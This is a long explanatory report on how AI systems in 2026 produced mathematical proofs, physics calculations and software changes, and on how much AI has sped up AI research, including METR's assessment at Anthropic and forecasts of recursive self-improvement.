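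However, intelligibility is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Hardly anyone has understood the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, yet mathematicians have relied on the result for decades. If a proof must be intelligible to count as a solution, it is hard to say how many people have to understand it.

### What slow work leaves behind

Terence Tao argues that slow human work has valuable by-products. People who spend years on a problem become experts, learn how the parts of a field fit together, and find out which approaches fail. An answer that arrives in four days need not produce any of this. De Toffoli and Duede add that solving problems used to be a fair measure of progress because mathematicians developed theories and trained students along the way. If machines solve problems without doing either, the number of solved problems becomes a much worse measure.

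AI systems could be better than people at recording failed approaches. Mathematicians rarely publish theirs, while the Navier–Stokes agents presumably described many in their messages. A company could publish such a record for other AI systems to search. Expertise is harder to replace with a published record. Mathematicians carry experience from one problem to the next, but a language model normally keeps nothing from a session unless someone saves its notes or trains a later model on them.

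### Using a theorem before anyone understands its proof

People can often use a theorem without knowing why it is true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, the test needs to try only the numbers up to 2(ln n)² to decide whether n is prime. For a 100-digit number this means at most about 106,000 short calculations, whereas dividing by every possible factor could take around 10^50. The Lean proof removed the assumption at once, along with the same assumption in many other papers. (The practical gain from this example is small, because a slower test that needs no assumption has existed since 2002.)

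Machines can build on one another's results too, as the Navier–Stokes agents did with the theorem about fluids without viscosity. In principle, AI systems could continue like this for a long time without any person following the proofs. They would still need someone or something to choose worthwhile questions.

Explanations can also come later, though the four-colour theorem shows that they may take a long time. In the 1990s mathematicians reduced the number of cases in its proof from well over a thousand to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof. But for at least four decades after Appel and Haken's proof, nobody found one that a person could check by hand.

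Mathematicians don't all share Thurston's priorities. *As Thurston Says* examines how scholars have used his essay, and contrasts the essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers and describe mathematical practice very differently.

### A machine proof that people took up

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can have many such pairs. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and it has 32 at a distance of √1,105. The grid can then be shrunk until such a distance equals one unit. Erdős's best grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a positive constant, so the exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement.

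In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from systems in which each number has many more coordinates, using more coordinates as the number of points grew. It then projected the points onto the plane.

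In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explained and simplified the model's proof. The model had built its points using several ordinary primes, but after reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that one was enough. In the simplified version the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, so n, the number of points, would need roughly 5 × 10^36 digits before the extra factor reached 2. Nobody will ever draw an arrangement that large, but the result is valuable because it refutes the conjecture and gives people a method to reuse.

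Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people had missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination. Someone had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect Erdős's old grid to generalise, and know enough advanced number theory to carry out the generalisation. In Bloom's view, the proof taught mathematicians that number theory matters more to such problems than they had thought, but it did not give them the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

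The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that people used the technique to disprove another major conjecture just one week later. This was the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. It says that a large set of N numbers must have close to N² different sums of two members or close to N² different products. Two sets of ten numbers show why people believed it:

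| Set | Different sums | Different products |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, …, 10 | 19 | 42 |
| 1, 2, 4, …, 512 | 55 | 19 |

In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians multiplied every member of a set with few products by every member of a set with few sums. Others had tried this with ordinary numbers, but it barely helped because powers of 2 spread out so fast. Number systems with many coordinates contain far more numbers that behave like powers of 2 without becoming too large. Using these systems, the four built sets of N numbers in which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products are both below N^(2 − c), where c is at least about 0.00000087. The method does not settle the conjecture for whole numbers.

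Bloom and colleagues credit OpenAI's counterexample with inspiring them to try. They produced nearly all the ideas themselves, but GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a short argument. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026), co-written by one of the four, extended the approach to related problems. So within weeks mathematicians were building on a machine proof in the ordinary incremental way. Conditions were unusually good, since nine experts had explained the proof and two of them, Bloom and Sawin, then used it.

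Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, found that a machine could have taken this step without the explanation. Huang used an April version of GPT-5.5 Pro, from before either disproof appeared, and turned off web search. The model disproved the sum-product conjecture in seven of eight trials. In the eighth, it correctly identified the gap in its own argument. An average trial used about 132,000 tokens, which would take roughly 11 hours to say aloud. Two of the seven proofs used a new construction that needs less number theory than the human one.

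However, Huang told the model that mathematicians had recently proved the conjecture false, so it did not have to decide whether to look for a counterexample, which Bloom considers one of the main obstacles. Huang replies that one could run separate attempts to prove and disprove a statement with about twice the computation. That is a good answer for a single conjecture, but someone must still decide which conjectures are worth attempting. Understanding the unit distance proof may have helped people more in choosing the next problem than in solving it.

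### How fast people can absorb machine proofs

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Experts can replace a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities, so each extra bit doubles their work. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs few hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to try number systems of increasing size. If he is right, this helps explain why specialists absorbed the proof so quickly. A proof with many surprising steps would take them much longer to absorb, even if a computer had checked it quickly.

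The Riemann proof is a harder test. The original Lean code would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page, and the shortest version, with about 76,000 lines, would fill about 1,500. Reading the original at an hour a page would take 170 years of full-time work, while the shortest version would take about nine months. But shorter code can be harder to follow, because a programmer can shorten a Lean proof by citing theorems from a library or letting an automatic command fill in the steps.

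OpenAI has formed groups of experts to explain its later results. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, proposed that researchers treat the October release like a notebook left by a dead mathematician, according to The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. Researchers can at least divide the reading. If each of the 722 manuscripts took a specialist two working days, one person would need about six years, but 361 specialists reading two each would finish in four days. If a similar release came every month, those specialists would spend about a fifth of their working time reading. A fast mind could write better explanations, but people would still read them at human speed.

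### Whether there will be successors

Explanations can help the next generation of mathematicians only if people stay in the field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that only 9% had become more likely to stay and that about 76% felt less motivated to work on research.

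The survey spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. The question also doesn't distinguish between someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% and someone who has decided to leave. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

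In written comments, respondents describe several ways machine proofs interfere with incremental work. One finds it harder to justify small steps towards a theory once an AI system has solved the problem the theory was meant for. Some no longer discuss unfinished work. Another respondent's project had stalled for several weeks because the respondent could not decipher the main theorem of a relevant AI-generated paper, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. Jaffe and Quinn feared this kind of roadblock, though here the ideas are missing rather than the proof.

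Other commenters were more positive. One now understands papers much faster because an AI system can usually answer questions that once had to wait for an adviser. Another never cared much about making discoveries personally and is happy to learn the answers from any source. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the comments. These are good evidence of the range of opinion but do not show how common each view is.

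More established mathematicians seem less anxious. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 people at a conference in July for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many expected AI to help them for some time. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that people would supply new theories and leave technical details to machines. But Jacob Tsimerman, another new medallist, expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians at their current work very soon. These interviews preceded the Navier–Stokes proof, so the more hopeful people may have changed their minds.

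Both groups worry about training. Students usually learn to do research by working on modest problems that an adviser thinks they can solve, and AI systems can now solve many of these first. Advisers could still assign such problems as exercises, but students would find it harder to publish the results and get jobs. Mathematicians might then gradually lose research skills. AI systems could keep proving theorems, but fewer people could judge which ones mattered.

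Some institutions have started to reward explanation. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. One survey respondent had suggested a similar rule for journals. A video shows that at least one person can present the argument, although an author could memorise an AI-written explanation. Despite the rule, the conference received about twice as many submissions as in previous years.

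A working group of 16 published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration warns that people may permanently lose some of their broader understanding of mathematics through automation, and that the threats fall most heavily on students and early-career researchers. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce, and asks them to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed journals or books. Journals can enforce such rules on people who need publications for their careers, but an AI company that releases its proofs directly has much less reason to comply.

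## AI in fields where answers must be tested in the world

A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but a chemist has to run an experiment and wait for the result. Theoretical physics lies between the two. Physicists can check many of their results by calculating them another way, but only observations can show whether a theory describes nature.

### Physics that a calculation can check

Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome is when particles interact. Many presumed that one kind of amplitude was always zero for gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara thought otherwise, but Guevara derived an extremely complicated expression that they could not simplify. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula, and an internal OpenAI model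 proved it after running for 12 hours, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

Strominger says his team might have found the trick the next day or never, so nobody can tell how much time the models saved. Alex Lupsasca, the physicist who invited him to OpenAI, had been stuck on an equation about magnetic fields around pulsars when an earlier model solved it in 11 minutes. The model used a formula from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, but made a typing error in the answer. Its broad knowledge of the literature seems to have helped at least as much as its speed.

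In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to calculate amplitudes, set AI companies a harder test. Physicists approximate an amplitude by adding corrections called loops, and they usually stop at two or three because each extra loop makes the calculation far larger. For six particles in a simplified theory, planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills, Lance Dixon's team had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel challenged the companies to reach nine with no more computing power than an academic could afford. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post for Anthropic, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a computational problem because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it.

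Two physicists at Anthropic described the problem to Claude in one sentence and told it to keep working, and it finished in a few days. Claude used Dixon's "bootstrap" method, which starts with every function that could be the answer and uses physical laws to eliminate the wrong ones, as in a sudoku. It also calculated the amplitude by a second route, which would have involved 1.85 million unknowns, too many for the computer's memory. IT之家's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录* describes how Claude used a symmetry to guess part of the answer and reduced the unknowns to 76,000.

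According to Zhang Mengran (张梦然, 2026) in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, the two routes gave the same values for all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients and cost $1,000 to $2,000 each. Dixon needed two weeks to confirm the result, longer than Claude had taken to produce it.

Comparing Claude's few days with Dixon's 12 years would be misleading, because Dixon's team spent those years developing the methods Claude used. Physicists were also close to nine loops without handing the whole problem to an AI. On 17 September, a Chinese group led by He Song published the core of the nine-loop answer. The physicists had built the framework themselves, and GPT-6 had worked out some of the constraints within it.

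In November an internal Anthropic model calculated a number that physicists had wanted since 2003. Its sign determines whether a quantum theory changes state abruptly or gradually, a change that corresponds to a gas of particles giving way to a black hole. The number was negative, so the change is abrupt, at least when the particles interact weakly. According to *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026), several copies of Claude worked on separate parts of the problem and compared their results with known cases. One set of coefficients came from a single method, but the researchers think any error there was too small to change the sign.

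### A theory of gravity without an experiment

Repeating a calculation in different ways can't show that a theory is true. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, published a preprint on combining general relativity with quantum mechanics. He said he worked it out in close collaboration with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, he claims to have combined the two theories, and he got a finite result for a process involving two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The traditional approximation gives infinity.

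The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than a dozen faults. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt. He says he has looked through thousands of papers with similar claims, none of them confirmed. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that it contains no testable hypothesis. Nirmalya Kajuri was milder and said that the paper contains material that would once have taken years to produce, and that without AI it would have attracted less excitement and less fierce criticism.

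Oppenheim's objection is the most damaging to this paper, because other physicists can settle it by working through the calculations. Woit's objection is a good reason to expect little, but it doesn't identify a mistake. Farmer's applies to most work on quantum gravity. Its effects are expected to become strong only at energies about 10^15 times higher than those in the largest particle collider, so physicists have almost no measurements for choosing between theories.

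A mind that produced such theories a thousand times faster would leave physicists with more theories but no more data, like Kepler without Tycho's observations. Such a mind could help more by designing a feasible experiment. Some physicists, for example, hope to detect quantum effects in the gravity between two tiny masses in a laboratory.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Most laboratory scientists can think of ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), a team from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck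 moves to later stages, such as testing.

These are scientists' own estimates, in a study partly by a company that sells AI. Seven hours is also a modest saving. Someone who did 45 hours of work in 38 and used the other seven for more of the same would get about 18% more done.

A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow without science slowing down. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two. If AI raises these numbers to 15 and nine, the backlog grows by six a month, even though the laboratory tests more than before and can choose the nine most promising ideas from a longer list.

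Robots can speed up testing. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, or about one every 17 minutes. It tested mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water and found one six times as active as the initial mixtures. An ordinary statistical program chose the experiments. Running that program faster would have saved almost no time, though a cleverer program might have needed fewer experiments.

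*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, an automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. Despite the number of mixtures tested, GPT-5 could use the results of one round to design the next only five times. Thinking faster could not have shortened a round, though GPT-5 might have learned more from each one by designing better tests, as the chemist with 1,000 samples did by combining them into ten mixtures. The experiment covered only one protein, so it is weak evidence about drugs, which have to work in patients.

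### Programs that a computer can test

Software engineers can often test a change in seconds. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses this to improve programs through variation and selection. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its archive, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
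2. It shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes.
3. It runs the changed program, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
4. It stores the new version and its score in the archive, where promising versions can become the starting point for later changes.

AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of earlier attempts in several partly separate populations, so one early leader doesn't displace everything else. Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups preserved different approaches in a similar way. AlphaEvolve has an advantage over Arthur and Polak's circuit program, which wired components together at random, because its language model, Gemini, has learned from human code which changes are likely to work. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the system one at a time on two problems. It did worse without the archive or with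 only a small language model.

They also tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of its results were:

| Task | Earlier result | With AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers | 49 | 48 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one of the same size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
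| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | existing rule | recovered 0.7% of computing capacity |
| A routine used in training Gemini | existing code | 23% faster, cutting training time by 1% |

The first two gains are the smallest possible, and the other two are small percentages that are valuable because of Google's scale. The 49 multiplications came from using Strassen's method twice. The 48-multiplication method gives a matrix multiplication exponent of about 2.79, compared with Strassen's 2.81. OpenAI's later proof that the exponent is 9/4 used a theoretical argument that would have been hard to reach by making small changes to a program and scoring each one. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, so they left out problems that require experiments by hand.

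Automatic tests also make it possible to change a very large program quickly. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so Claude translated an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully.

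Bun's tests check how programs behave when they run on it, so engineers can use the same tests whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. Rust's compiler also rejects many common memory errors before a program runs. Claude could therefore find many of its own mistakes in the translation without asking anyone. But translation suits AI unusually well because the old program defines the right behaviour, whereas someone writing a new program has to decide what it should do. Tests can also miss faults that nobody thought to look for.

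### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI researchers can also score a new model automatically, but they may first need weeks and many expensive chips to train it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI had sped up this work at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

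The main measure is AECI, an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

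METR ruled out one simple explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models in that study were much weaker, but the programmers' mistake is a reason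 to treat the figure of 12 with caution.

If the figure is roughly right, researchers who work 12 times as fast only double the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers an explanation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that output grows with the square root of their product, as in the σ = 1 row of the growth model. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers must then do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). She raises this to about ten because faster progress also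 uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring, however many people it added. Her comparison is very close to this report's definition of a fast mind, and she estimates that a tenfold gain in speed only doubles progress. By Amdahl's law, making thinking ten times faster would double progress if thinking had taken up about 56% of the time.

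Her figure of ten depends on her assumption about σ, so it can't confirm that assumption. If σ is 0.5, unlimited thought with the same experiments could at most double the rate at which researchers improve algorithms, and a doubling is the bottom of the range she needs. METR's result is therefore mild evidence that thought can partly replace experiments in AI research. But AI may also have helped by making experiments more efficient, which would produce the same acceleration without replacing any of them.

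Outsiders can't examine these possibilities, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some points.

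METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It found that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people and can't yet make the most important contributions alone. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence of whether models are getting better at choosing what to work on.

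### Two forecasts that differ over computing power

Some forecasters think AI will soon accelerate its own development too. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works, which they can test by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If so, the transformer resembles Maynard's work on prime gaps, whose ingredients went unused for eight years.

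Cindy Wu objected that finding a good measure is most of the work, because models can learn to score well without becoming more capable. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measures that don't depend on a particular design, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. It also points out that researchers built the transformer for translation and then found that it worked for many other tasks. These answers are reasonable for general learning ability but less convincing for fields such as medicine, where good measures may take years to collect.

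In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. This would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models very different. In Derex's terms, he expects a great deal of Type I improvement and much less Type II.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving their own software very quickly with a fixed amount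 of computing power. Patel's forecast relies on much the same idea, since he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Charles Jones's equation for producing ideas shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers. The software's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1), where A is the software's current quality. If λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, and each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before. But if research also needs experiments, and the chips for those are fixed too, Cotra's square root halves λ to 0.375. The exponent becomes −0.125, and each doubling takes about 9% longer than the one before. METR's figures can't show which case is closer to the truth, because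 Anthropic was not limited to a fixed amount of computing power.
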